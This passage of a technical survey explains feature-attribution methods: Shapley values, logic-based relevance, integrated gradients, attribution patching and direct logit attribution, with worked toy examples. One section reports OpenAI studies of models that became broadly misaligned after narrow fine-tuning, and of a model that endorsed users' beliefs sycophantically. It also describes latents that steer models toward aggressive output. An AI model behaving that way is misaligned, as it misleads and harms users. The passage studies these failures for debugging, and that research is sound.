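where |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in payoff when i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. One can therefore imagine adding the features one at a time in random order, noting how much the payoff changes when i arrives, and averaging over all orders.

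Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four rules. The scores add up to the payoff with all features present minus the payoff with none (completeness). Two features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores. If a payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two (linearity). A feature that never changes the payoff gets a score of zero.

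The last rule seems to guarantee that non-drivers get a score of zero. However, it refers to the payoff v, and a model cannot run with features missing. Someone has to decide which values to fill in for the absent features, and there are two main options. Conditional filling averages the output over the cases in the data that share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

Interventional filling keeps the known features at their current values and draws the absent ones from the data without regard to the known ones:

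v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

The absent features are drawn together, so they keep their dependence on one another.

Take the five-feature model with everything on. The output is 3 and its average over the data is 1.5, which leaves 1.5 to share out. Under conditional filling, learning that b is on reveals that a is on too, which raises the expected output by 1. If a is already known, b adds nothing. The score of b is therefore the total weight of the sets that contain neither a nor b. One such set is empty, three have one member, three have two and one has three:

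φ_b = (1·24 + 3·6 + 3·4 + 1·6) / 120 = 60/120 = 0.5.

Under interventional filling, switching b on doesn't affect the values drawn for a, so it never changes the expected output. As a result, b gets 0 and a gets the full 1. Both methods give c and d 0.25 each, because whichever is switched on first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing.

| Feature | Relevance for prediction | Shapley value, conditional | Shapley value, interventional | Can it influence y? |
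|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | weak | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| b | weak | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| c | weak | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| d | weak | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| e | none | 0 | 0 | no |

Interventional filling gives the right list. Conditional filling gives b twice the score of c or d, much as correlation did. The scores of c and d also depend on drawing absent features jointly. If c and d were drawn independently, at least one would be on in three quarters of the draws, and each would score only 0.125.

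Exact calculation is feasible here because there are only 32 sets, but each additional feature doubles that number. KernelSHAP, a method in the widely used SHAP software, samples sets instead of using all of them.

### The dispute over absent features

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, defined the payoff by conditional filling. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it by interventional filling, assuming the features were independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is itself the right definition. They wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version, as Aas, Jullum and Løland had done.

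Their simplest example is a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ whose two inputs are always equal and are on half the time. When both are on, conditional filling gives each input 0.25, although x₂ does not appear in the formula. The zero rule still holds for v, which changes when x₂ becomes known, but it doesn't carry over to f.

The general argument separates a feature of a real object, such as a person's income, from the number that someone enters into the algorithm. Whatever causes what in the world, the inputs cause the output. Setting an input by hand breaks its link with the other inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution. In the notation of Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value set by intervention,

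E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

and the right-hand side is interventional filling. The only causal knowledge this takes is that the inputs determine the output. It yields no conclusion about causes in the world, which would require further conditions such as those that Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) set out in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*.

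Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, but these add little to the argument. They defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its average, and measured how far each method's scores were from that. For a linear model, interventional filling yields exactly this product, so the result followed from how they defined the true contribution.

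If one accepts the argument, a nonzero interventional score, computed exactly, proves that the feature can influence the output, but a score of zero doesn't prove that it can't. In the linear model of five-year mortality, a person of exactly average age gets a score of zero for age, yet entering a different age would change the predicted risk. Janzing and colleagues consider such zeros reasonable because the scores explain why an output differs from the average, and an average value contributes nothing to that difference. Scores from a single input can therefore miss a driver.

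The main objection to interventional filling is that it feeds the model unrealistic inputs. Scoring c in the five-feature model requires running it with c on and d off, which never happens in the data. A trained model has had no examples of such inputs, so its output on them may be arbitrary. König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, warn that this kind of extrapolation can mislead. Conditional filling stays within the data, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that it requires estimating the conditional expectations.

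The alternative functions y* = y + t(b − a) all match the data, and conditional filling gives them all the same scores. Interventional filling scores a at (2 − t)/2 and b at t/2, so at t = −5 the scores are 3.5 and −2.5. Someone who plans to change b alone needs to know about this difference, but it doesn't matter to someone who will only ever see a and b together.

Conditional values also suit questions about the data, such as whether a model's predictions reflect a person's ethnicity even though ethnicity is not an input. Chen and colleagues describe the choice between conditional and interventional values as one between being true to the data and being true to the model. The two methods agree when the features are independent. Interventional filling is the better definition of influence inside the model's computation. An unrealistic input still shows what the model computes, though it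 may reveal little about how the model behaves on the inputs it receives in ordinary use.

### Features that guarantee a prediction

Some researchers reject both versions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define a feature's relevance using logic instead of averages. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

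Equivalently, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that one could change to get a different prediction.

When every feature in the five-feature model is on, the minimal sets that guarantee an output of 3 are {a, c} and {a, d}. Feature a is therefore necessary, c and d are relevant, and b and e are irrelevant, which matches the wiring. But this result requires checking all 32 combinations of features. If we checked only the eight that occur in the data, {b, c} and {b, d} would also guarantee a 3, and b would become relevant. The logical method therefore has the same problem with duplicate features as averaging does, unless the analysis includes inputs that never occur.

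Huang and Marques-Silva use small functions to show that Shapley values can disagree with this criterion. One has four on/off features and outputs 1 for exactly six of the sixteen possible inputs:

0111, 1010, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111.

Consider the input 0011, where features 3 and 4 are on and the output is 0. No input with features 1 and 2 both off gives a 1, so those two values guarantee the 0. Feature 2 being off and feature 4 being on also guarantee it. There are no other minimal sets, which makes features 1, 2 and 4 relevant and feature 3 irrelevant. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the features are independent and both ways of filling in give the same Shapley values:

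| Feature | Relevant to the output at 0011? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | −1/8 |
| 2 | yes | −1/3 |
| 3 | no | 1/12 |
| 4 | yes | 0 |

The irrelevant feature 3 gets a nonzero score, while the relevant feature 4 gets a score of zero because its contributions cancel. Learning feature 4 raises the expected output by 1/8 when only feature 1 is known and lowers it by 1/8 when only feature 2 is known. When feature 3 is known as well, the changes are 1/4 and −1/4. In all other cases, learning feature 4 doesn't change the expected output. Feature 4 does influence the output, since changing the input from 1011 to 1010 changes the output from 0 to 1.

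If the scores are meant to measure causal influence, the zero for feature 4 is a failure. The score for feature 3 is less clearly wrong. Changing the input from 0101 to 0111 changes the output from 0 to 1, so feature 3 has a causal effect on the function's output, even though it is irrelevant to guaranteeing this one prediction.

A decision tree in Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), *Explainability is NOT a Game*, has the same property. When all four features are off, the tree outputs 0, and the only minimal sufficient set is features 2, 3 and 4, so feature 1 is irrelevant to that prediction. But when feature 4 is on, switching feature 1 on changes the output from 1 to 0. An irrelevant feature may therefore be unsafe to change if another feature changes too.

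The counterexamples matter more if they are common. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examined whether irrelevant features can get nonzero scores, whether they can outrank relevant ones, and whether relevant ones can get zero. The first counterexamples came from brute-force searches through functions of a few variables. Huang and Marques-Silva then proved that functions with these problems exist for any number of features above two or three, depending on the problem.

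*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers two possible objections. The first is that other definitions of the Shapley value might do better, and the paper answers that it uses the well-established one. The second is that the example classifiers are small and artificial, and the paper points to the many counterexamples already found. This second answer is only partly convincing, because proving that bad functions exist at every size doesn't show how often training produces one.

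A defender could also say that Shapley values were never meant to find sufficient sets. Huang and Marques-Silva object that nobody has proved that they capture any other specific property of explanations. That criticism is fair for the general rules, but interventional filling does guarantee that a feature with a nonzero score influences the output, though not the converse. Logic-based relevance is limited in practice because it needs a prediction that stays exactly the same when other features change, such as a class label. If the prediction were a raw score that shifts slightly with every input, almost every feature would be relevant.

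### An impossibility theorem

Different attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a result that limits this hope for methods that are complete and linear, including the Shapley value and integrated gradients, a method based on slopes. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, using the scores to infer how the model responds to changes near the current input can be no better than random guessing.

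A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often and is currently 2. Model P outputs 0, 4 and 5 for these values, and model Q outputs 5, 4 and 0. Both have an average output of 3 and a current output of 4, so any complete method that compares the output with its average must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. But raising the feature to 3 increases P's output by 1 and lowers Q's by 4. The same thing happens in larger models that add up a separate function of each feature, because linearity and the zero rule make each feature's score equal the score it would have alone.

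The theorem leaves several options. If the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's interventional score by the difference between its value and its average gives the coefficient exactly, provided that difference isn't zero. A method that is not complete or not linear also falls outside the theorem's conditions, though it won't necessarily do better. The simplest option is to ask a definite question and run the model again to answer it. In the example, a single run with the feature set to 3 distinguishes P from Q.

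The theorem is also consistent with the one-way guarantee. In both P and Q, the score of 1 correctly implies that the feature has an influence, but it doesn't give the direction of that influence for the change someone has in mind.

### Causal graphs for black boxes

Changing one feature and rerunning the model is harder when the feature is not one of the model's inputs. For example, an auditor may want to know whether an image classifier depends on the shape of a bird's wing, but the classifier takes pixels as input, and no single pixel value controls the wing's shape. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) addresses this case for an auditor who can run a model but not look inside it.

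The auditor runs the model on images that people have annotated with such features and records its predictions. An algorithm called FCI then looks for a causal graph that fits the combined data. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link whenever a statistical test finds the two independent, possibly after taking other variables into account. From the pattern of deletions, it works out the direction of some of the remaining links. The auditor adds one piece of knowledge, that a prediction cannot cause what is in the picture. A link between a feature Z and the prediction Ŷ can then take three forms:

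- Z → Ŷ means that the feature is a cause of the prediction.
- Z ↔ Ŷ means that it is not a cause, and that the two share an unrecorded common cause.
- Z ∘→ Ŷ means that it may be a cause, but that the data cannot rule out an unrecorded common cause.

Sani and colleagues tested this on simulated images of bars, circles and triangles. They built the classifier so that its output depended only on the vertical and horizontal bars. Triangles were more likely in images with a horizontal bar, so they were associated with the output too. When the researchers left the horizontal bar out of the recorded features, FCI still marked the vertical bar as a possible cause and the triangle as merely associated. The link between the triangle and the output also showed that some cause was missing from the recorded features.

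Even a Shapley value designed to account for causes can be wrong when features are missing. Sani and colleagues give a model whose prediction includes the product of two features, μZ₁Z₃. If the analyst leaves out Z₃ and Z₁ is at its average, the calculated score for Z₁ is zero. The correct score is −μ·cov(Z₁, Z₃)/2, which can be far from zero.

They then applied the method to two real classifiers. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy, they ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape came out most consistently as possible causes. For a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 75% accuracy, the most consistent were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lung, all of which doctors associate with the disease. Pixel-based methods such as SHAP highlighted much of the bird or the lung, so they could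 not separate wing shape from wing pattern. The graphs' conclusions are plausible, but nobody knows the true causes for these networks. They could check the method against a known answer only in the simulation, which was one simple case.

The method also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing link in the true graph. The five-feature model violates this assumption. Because a and b each make the other redundant, FCI can delete the links from both to y. Sani and colleagues therefore exclude features that determine one another. Their method can handle a feature that is partly correlated with a real driver, but not an exact duplicate of one. They also note that simulated interventions, where possible, may be more informative. For example, someone who can redraw an image without its triangle can rerun the classifier and measure the triangle's effect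 directly instead of inferring it from a graph.

### Direct and associative importance

A feature that the model doesn't use may still matter to an auditor if it is associated with the prediction. König and colleagues describe a hiring model that uses zip code and job experience but not ethnicity. If ethnicity is associated with zip code, it is also associated with the predictions. A measure of direct importance counts only what the model uses, so it gives ethnicity a score of zero. A measure of associative importance gives ethnicity a positive score but doesn't identify which input carries the information.

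Their method, DEDACT, links the two measures. To compute either one, the researcher replaces the inputs with random values, then restores some information and measures how much the model's error falls. To measure direct importance, the researcher restores one input. To measure associative importance, the researcher uses one variable to reconstruct every input that depends on it. DEDACT adds two intermediate steps. One restores an input only as far as a chosen variable can predict it, which measures how much of the input's direct importance comes from that variable. The other uses the variable to reconstruct a single input, which measures how much of the variable's associative importance comes through that input.

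In the five-feature model, let the error be the squared difference from the correct y. Replacing all five inputs with those of another random case gives an average error of 2.5. Knowing b lets us restore both b and a, which lowers the error to 0.5, so the associative importance of b is 2. Restoring only input a from the value of b gives the same reduction of 2, and restoring only input b gives none. All of b's importance therefore comes through a, and its direct importance is 0. In terms of influence, b is a non-driver, and the decomposition fully explains its association with the output.

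König and colleagues give a medical example in which a diagnostic model learns from labels wrongly influenced by a blood test for prostate cancer. The model doesn't receive the test result, but one of its inputs is how much the patient cycles, which affects that result. In their simulation, DEDACT traced the test's influence to the cycling input and attributed all of that input's importance to the test, which suggested removing cycling from the model. Associative importance alone would have revealed the test's influence but not which input to remove.

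The simulations used only linear relationships with normally distributed noise, which make the required conditional distributions easy to estimate. The estimates may be poor for other data. DEDACT also reconstructs inputs separately and then combines them, so it can produce the same unrealistic combinations as interventional filling.

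## Estimating a feature's contribution from gradients

Exact Shapley values require a run of the model for every set of features. For a language model, even one run per feature can be too many. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe work at OpenAI that typically uses a dictionary of 2 million latents. At a tenth of a second per run, removing the latents one at a time would take more than two days for a single prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each needs its own run.

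Sparsity somewhat reduces the number of interventions needed, because zero-ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. But mean ablation and patching can change inactive latents too, and most studies use many prompts. Researchers therefore often estimate all the effects at once from a gradient, and run real interventions only on a short list of latents.

### The first-order estimate

All the interventions on a latent described so far have the form x′ = x + (t − zⱼ)dⱼ, where t is the activity that the experimenter wants the latent to have. Let F(x) be the output that the later layers compute from the activation vector x, and let g be the gradient of F at x, which says how fast the output changes as each entry of x grows. For a small step, the output changes by roughly the step multiplied by the gradient. Here the step is (t − zⱼ)dⱼ, so

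F(x′) − F(x) ≈ (t − zⱼ)(dⱼ·g).

The factor dⱼ·g is the slope of the output along the latent's direction, and t − zⱼ is the planned change in its activity. Attribution is usually the same quantity with the sign reversed,

Aⱼ = (zⱼ − t)(dⱼ·g),

so that a positive score means that the latent raises the output compared with what it would be at activity t. If a latent is active at several tokens, its scores at those tokens add up.

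This method saves computation because g is the same for every latent. Computing g takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and each latent then requires only multiplying two vectors. If t comes from another prompt, that prompt also needs a forward pass. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced this version as a linear approximation to activation patching.

In the earlier example, a latent has activity 6 on the current prompt, 1 on average and 2 on another prompt. If dⱼ·g is 0.5, its attribution is 3 against a baseline of zero, 2.5 against its average and 2 against the other prompt. These estimates are exact if the slope stays at 0.5 from 6 down to t. If the slope changes, they can be wrong in size or even in sign, although the sign was right in over 90% of the single-latent ablations by Guo and colleagues.

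### Activity, gradient and attribution

A latent's attribution is its activity zⱼ multiplied by the gradient dⱼ·g, so it is large only when both are large. The activity measures how strongly the latent is present, even if nothing later depends on it. The gradient measures how much the output would move if the latent became more active, and it can be large for a latent that is currently inactive.

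A latent with activity 8 and gradient 0 ranks high by activity, and one with activity 0 and gradient 3 ranks high by gradient. Both have an attribution of 0 against a zero baseline, while a latent with activity 2 and gradient 1.5 has an attribution of 3.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing conclude that the gradient is better for finding latents that can steer a model towards a given answer, while attribution is better for finding the latents that produced an answer the model actually gave. They recommend computing attribution on answers the model itself generated, since text written by someone else may have had other causes.

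### Backups in the five-feature model

We can take gradients in the five-feature model by letting the features have any value between 0 and 1 and keeping the formula y = 2a + c + d − cd. The slopes are 2 for a, 1 − d for c, 1 − c for d, and 0 for b and e. With every feature on and a baseline of zero, a scores 2 and the other four score 0. The estimate correctly classifies b, which correlation could not separate from a, as a non-driver, but it also classifies the two backups, c and d, as non-drivers.

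The estimate gives the exact effect of removing any one feature, because the formula is linear in each feature taken alone. Removing c while d stays on does leave y unchanged. But adding the scores for c and d gives the wrong effect for removing both: the sum is zero, while y would fall from 3 to 2.

The result also depends on the input. When every feature is off, the gradients are 2 for a, 1 for c and d, and 0 for b and e, so the features with nonzero gradients happen to be the correct drivers. The attributions at that input are all zero because no feature is active.

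Integrated gradients recover the backups without leaving the all-on input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method for input features. It moves all the features together in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + s(x − x′)) ds,

where s runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

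In the five-feature model, c and d both equal s on this path. The slopes of c and d are therefore both 1 − s, which falls from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5.

| Feature | Activity | Gradient | Attribution | Integrated gradients | Fall in y if removed alone | Can it influence y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
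| d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| e | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The integrated gradients add up to 3, the full difference between the output and its baseline value, while the plain attributions add up to only 2. But the 0.5 for c is a share of a joint effect, so it is wrong by 0.5 as a prediction of what happens when c alone is turned off.

### Saturation

A gradient can also miss a feature that has no backup if the output has saturated. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient-based attribution assigns x zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the integrated gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in output.

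Removing one feature is enough to expose this kind of saturation, but it wouldn't expose the pair c and d. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the harder case with a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are on, the gradient is zero, and switching off either one alone doesn't change the output.

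Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input. It multiplies ratios of finite changes instead of the slopes used in ordinary backpropagation. In the example, the sum of the inputs rises from 0 to 2 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and each input gets a score of 0.5. DeepLIFT needs only a single backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that ratios of finite changes do not obey the chain rule, so DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

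Both methods leave the choice of baseline to the user. The common shortcut of multiplying the gradient by the feature's value amounts to choosing zero. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against. The choice affects the scores. In the five-feature model, changing the baseline from zero to each feature's average of 0.5 lowers the integrated gradient of a from 2 to 1, and those of c and d from 0.5 to 0.125.

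Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path with a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, theirs is the only one that always gives equal scores to two features with the same role and values. This is why c and d get equal shares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such theorems fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the scores still depend on assumptions.

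Integrated gradients can also assign zero to a feature that influences the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Along the straight path from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit and x₂ gets zero. A Shapley-style average over orderings gives each feature 1/2. They call the preference between the two results somewhat subjective. For a list of drivers, however, the zero is misleading, because setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

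### Refinements for language models

Researchers have adapted these ideas to heads, neurons and latents, but "integrated gradients" can then mean two different calculations. One moves all the components together, as above. The other moves a single component and leaves the rest at their current values. This second version corrects for saturation in one component and estimates the effect of a single removal more accurately, but it cannot reveal a backup. In the five-feature model it gives c a score of 0, because the slope of c stays at zero as long as d is on.

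Kramár and colleagues look for components that attribution patching wrongly ranks low. Attention is one source of these errors. A head attends to tokens according to how well a query from one token matches the keys of others. If almost all of its attention already goes to one token, a small change to a key or query has hardly any effect, so the gradient is close to zero. But replacing the key with one from another prompt may still redirect the head completely. Kramár and colleagues therefore calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes.

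Another source of error is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting scores.

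GradDrop can even recover the backups in the five-feature model. For example, a network might pass 2a + c + d straight to the output while a later layer computes cd and subtracts it. With every feature on, c has a slope of 1 along the direct route and −1 through the later layer, which cancel. Blocking that layer leaves the 1, so c gets a positive score. This score would be a false positive under Kramár and colleagues' definition of a component's contribution as the effect of changing it alone, but it is correct if the aim is to find everything that can influence the output.

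The recommended procedure patches components in order of their estimated effect, which removes false positives from the top of the list but can't recover a driver that the estimate placed near the bottom. It then patches random subsets of the remaining components, which gives a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with real patching for 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. This error ran from 7% to 69%. It was 15 to 22% on sentences in which the model must choose between two names, and 42 to 69% on factual recall. Zhang and Wang also changed the prompts differently in these two tasks, swapping names in the first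 and putting a random token into the prompt in the second.

In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small. A researcher who tested only the top 20 by estimated effect would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the curvature of the network after the patched component. Curvature inside the component itself was a poor guide, with a correlation of only 0.04 between the two. For a change δ to the activation, they add the next term of the Taylor series:

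F(x + δ) − F(x) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. They never compute H as a whole, because a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly. For large changes they split δ into several steps and recompute the derivatives at each one.

With five steps, the error on the name task fell to between 3 and 18%, but on factual recall it was still 32 to 64%. A single step can increase the error, as it did on the name task in Pythia-410M, from 22% to 47%. In the nine combinations that were also tested with integrated gradients run one component at a time, the two methods usually had similar errors. The correction improves the estimates for the name task, but on factual recall they remain too inaccurate to replace interventions, at least with random-token changes.

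None of this identifies c and d when everything is on, because the estimated effect of removing either one alone is already exact. The second derivative with respect to both features, which is −1, captures the backup. Including it changes the predicted effect of removing c and d together from 0 to the correct −1. Zhang and Wang leave out such cross terms because their number grows with the square of the number of components. A dictionary of 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs.

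*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses measured errors to correct the gradient estimates. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign, so the method patches a small sample of components, takes their median error and adds it to the estimates for the components it hasn't patched. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. A component's error also tends to recur across prompts of the same task, and corrections learned from a few prompts cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79%.

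### OpenAI's latent attribution study

The study by Dupré la Tour and Mossing applies attribution to a problem that OpenAI had previously approached by comparing latents' activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined models that began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on narrow bad examples, such as wrong car-maintenance advice. They compared the average activity of 2.1 million latents before and after this training, kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered with each one.

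That method needs two closely related models. It can also miss important latents, because the latents whose activity rose most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead use pairs of answers from a single model to the same prompt, where one answer shows the behaviour and the other does not.

For each answer they start from mean ablation. Let L be the log-loss of the answer, which is higher the less probable the model finds it. Let xₜ be the activation vector at token t of the prompt, x̄ the average activation vector over many prompts, and gₜ the gradient of L at xₜ. Replacing the part of xₜ that lies along dⱼ by its average changes the loss by

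ΔL = L(xₜ·dⱼ set to x̄·dⱼ) − L(unchanged) ≈ −(gₜ·dⱼ)((xₜ − x̄)·dⱼ).

A positive value means that ablating the latent would make the answer less probable, so the latent was supporting the answer. The method averages the estimate over the tokens of the prompt, subtracts the average for the other answer, and averages the difference over all pairs.

A language model processes the prompt before it writes the answer, so xₜ is the same for both answers in a pair, and only the gradients differ in the subtraction. The score therefore picks out directions along which the prompt's activations are unusual and which favour one answer over the other. Comparing the latents' activity on the prompt between the two answers would show no difference.

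The formula also differs from the usual one by using the projection xₜ·dⱼ instead of the activity zⱼ that the encoder computes. Because decoder directions overlap, a latent with zero activity can have a nonzero projection, and part of its score may come from other latents whose directions overlap with its own.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of answers for the first case, a model that had become broadly misaligned after being trained to give inaccurate health information. They used 148 pairs for the second, a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. In each case, they took the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference and the 100 whose activity differed most between the model and a separate, well-behaved one. They then steered with every latent on both lists and had GPT-5 grade the answers.

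In both cases, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour than the other list did, and the average change was larger. The same latent had the highest attribution in both cases. It also produced the bad behaviour more strongly than any other latent on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The texts that activate it most are heated political arguments, and steering with it makes answers aggressive and inflammatory. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

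This is good evidence that attribution gives a better short list than differences in activity do, at least for these two behaviours, but weaker evidence that the scores are accurate. The score estimates what would happen if the latent's projection went back to its average, whereas steering adds or subtracts a chosen amount regardless of how active the latent was. Steering away from the behaviour was at least done in the model that had produced the bad answers. The figures of 53% and 40% came from steering towards it in the separate model. They show that the latent can produce the behaviour there, but not how much it contributed to the original answers.

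The gradient is, by their own distinction, the better guide to what steering can achieve, so a ranking by gradient alone would have been a natural comparison. Mean-ablating the top 100 latents one at a time would have tested the attribution scores directly, which is feasible for so few latents.

### Direct logit attribution

If the output is a logit, there is an even cheaper score that needs no backward pass. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, so whatever a latent contributes is still part of the total at the end unless later layers cancel it. The model then computes the logit of each token v by multiplying the final total by a vector uᵥ, the token's column in the unembedding matrix. Apart from a normalization step just before this, the latent's direct effect on the logit is

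zⱼ(dⱼ·uᵥ).

For the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", uᵥ becomes the difference between the two names' vectors. The product dⱼ·uᵥ depends only on the model's weights, so a researcher can list the tokens a latent promotes without running any text. Wang and colleagues use such lists to describe latents, as do Dupre la Tour and Mossing, whose top latents for misalignment included ones aligned with "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

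Liu and Deng tested whether this alignment predicts a latent's effect on the output. They selected latents whose ten best-aligned tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and whose scores were concentrated on few tokens. For example, one latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". They ablated up to 100 of these latents per layer and measured the logit of each latent's best-aligned token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. It was only 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison latents that were active at the same position but had no coherent set of best-aligned tokens. Each test used the prompt that activated the latent most, so effects on ordinary text are probably smaller.

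Direct logit attribution fails when a latent acts through later layers, because it keeps only the direct part of the gradient along dⱼ, which is dⱼ·uᵥ, and drops the indirect part that passes through those layers. In the network that sends 2a + c + d straight to the output and subtracts cd in a later layer, it scores a at 2 and c and d at 1 each. These are the right latents, but their scores add up to 4 when the output is 3. If c and d instead reached the output only through a later layer that checks whether either is on, both would score 0. Both networks compute the same function, so the score depends on how the network computes it as well as on the function itself.

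In real models, many latents have no clear direct effect on the output. By Liu and Deng's criteria, only about a quarter of latents in two Gemma 2 models align with a coherent group of output tokens, though that share depends on thresholds they set by inspection. Other latents affect which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. When Liu and Deng ablated latents whose weights suggested they would shape a head's queries, the head's attention changed by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as when they ablated comparison latents. This test measured only attention, so it doesn't show how much the output depends on it.

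In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents in the first layers align with coherent output tokens, while more than half do in the last layer. Many of the early latents respond to particular input tokens, and later layers do the remaining computation. A list of drivers based on direct logit attribution would tend to omit these early latents, even if the answer depended on them.

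## Removing and adding features to test their influence

A gradient only estimates how the output would change if a feature changed. To measure the effect, a researcher changes the feature and runs the model again. What this shows about the feature still depends on the edit and on the state of the other features. Removing a feature shows what the output would be without it while everything else stays in place, and adding a feature where it was absent shows what effect it can have. These two experiments often give different lists of drivers.

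### Necessary, sufficient and contributing features

Suppose we want to explain an event, such as a model choosing the right name, or y being at least 2. A feature is necessary for the event in a particular run if removing only that feature prevents the event. It is sufficient against a particular background if adding it to that background produces the event. It contributes if adding or removing it shifts the number that determines whether the event happens, even if the shift is too small to change the outcome. This sense of sufficiency is weaker than Huang and Marques-Silva's, which requires a sufficient set to guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take.

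| Feature | Fall in y when removed, with the rest on | Rise in y when added, with the rest off | Can it influence y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | yes |
| b | 0 | 0 | no |
| c | 0 | 1 | yes |
| d | 0 | 1 | yes |
| e | 0 | 0 | no |

In the five-feature model, a is necessary for y ≥ 2 when every feature is on, and sufficient for it when the others are off. No feature is necessary for y ≥ 1 when all are on, because removing a leaves y at 1, and removing either c or d leaves it at 3. But a, c and d are each sufficient for y ≥ 1 when the others are off.

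Single removal misses c and d, just as the gradient did, although removing both together lowers y by 1. Addition finds them both.

Addition has the opposite weakness. If the output were the product cd, adding c or d alone to the all-off state would leave the output at 0, while removing either one from the all-on state would lower it from 1 to 0. Running both experiments can still miss every driver. Suppose an output is 1 when at least two of three features are on, and 0 otherwise. Removing one feature from the all-on state leaves the output at 1, and adding one to the all-off state leaves it at 0. Yet each feature determines the output whenever exactly one of the other two is on.

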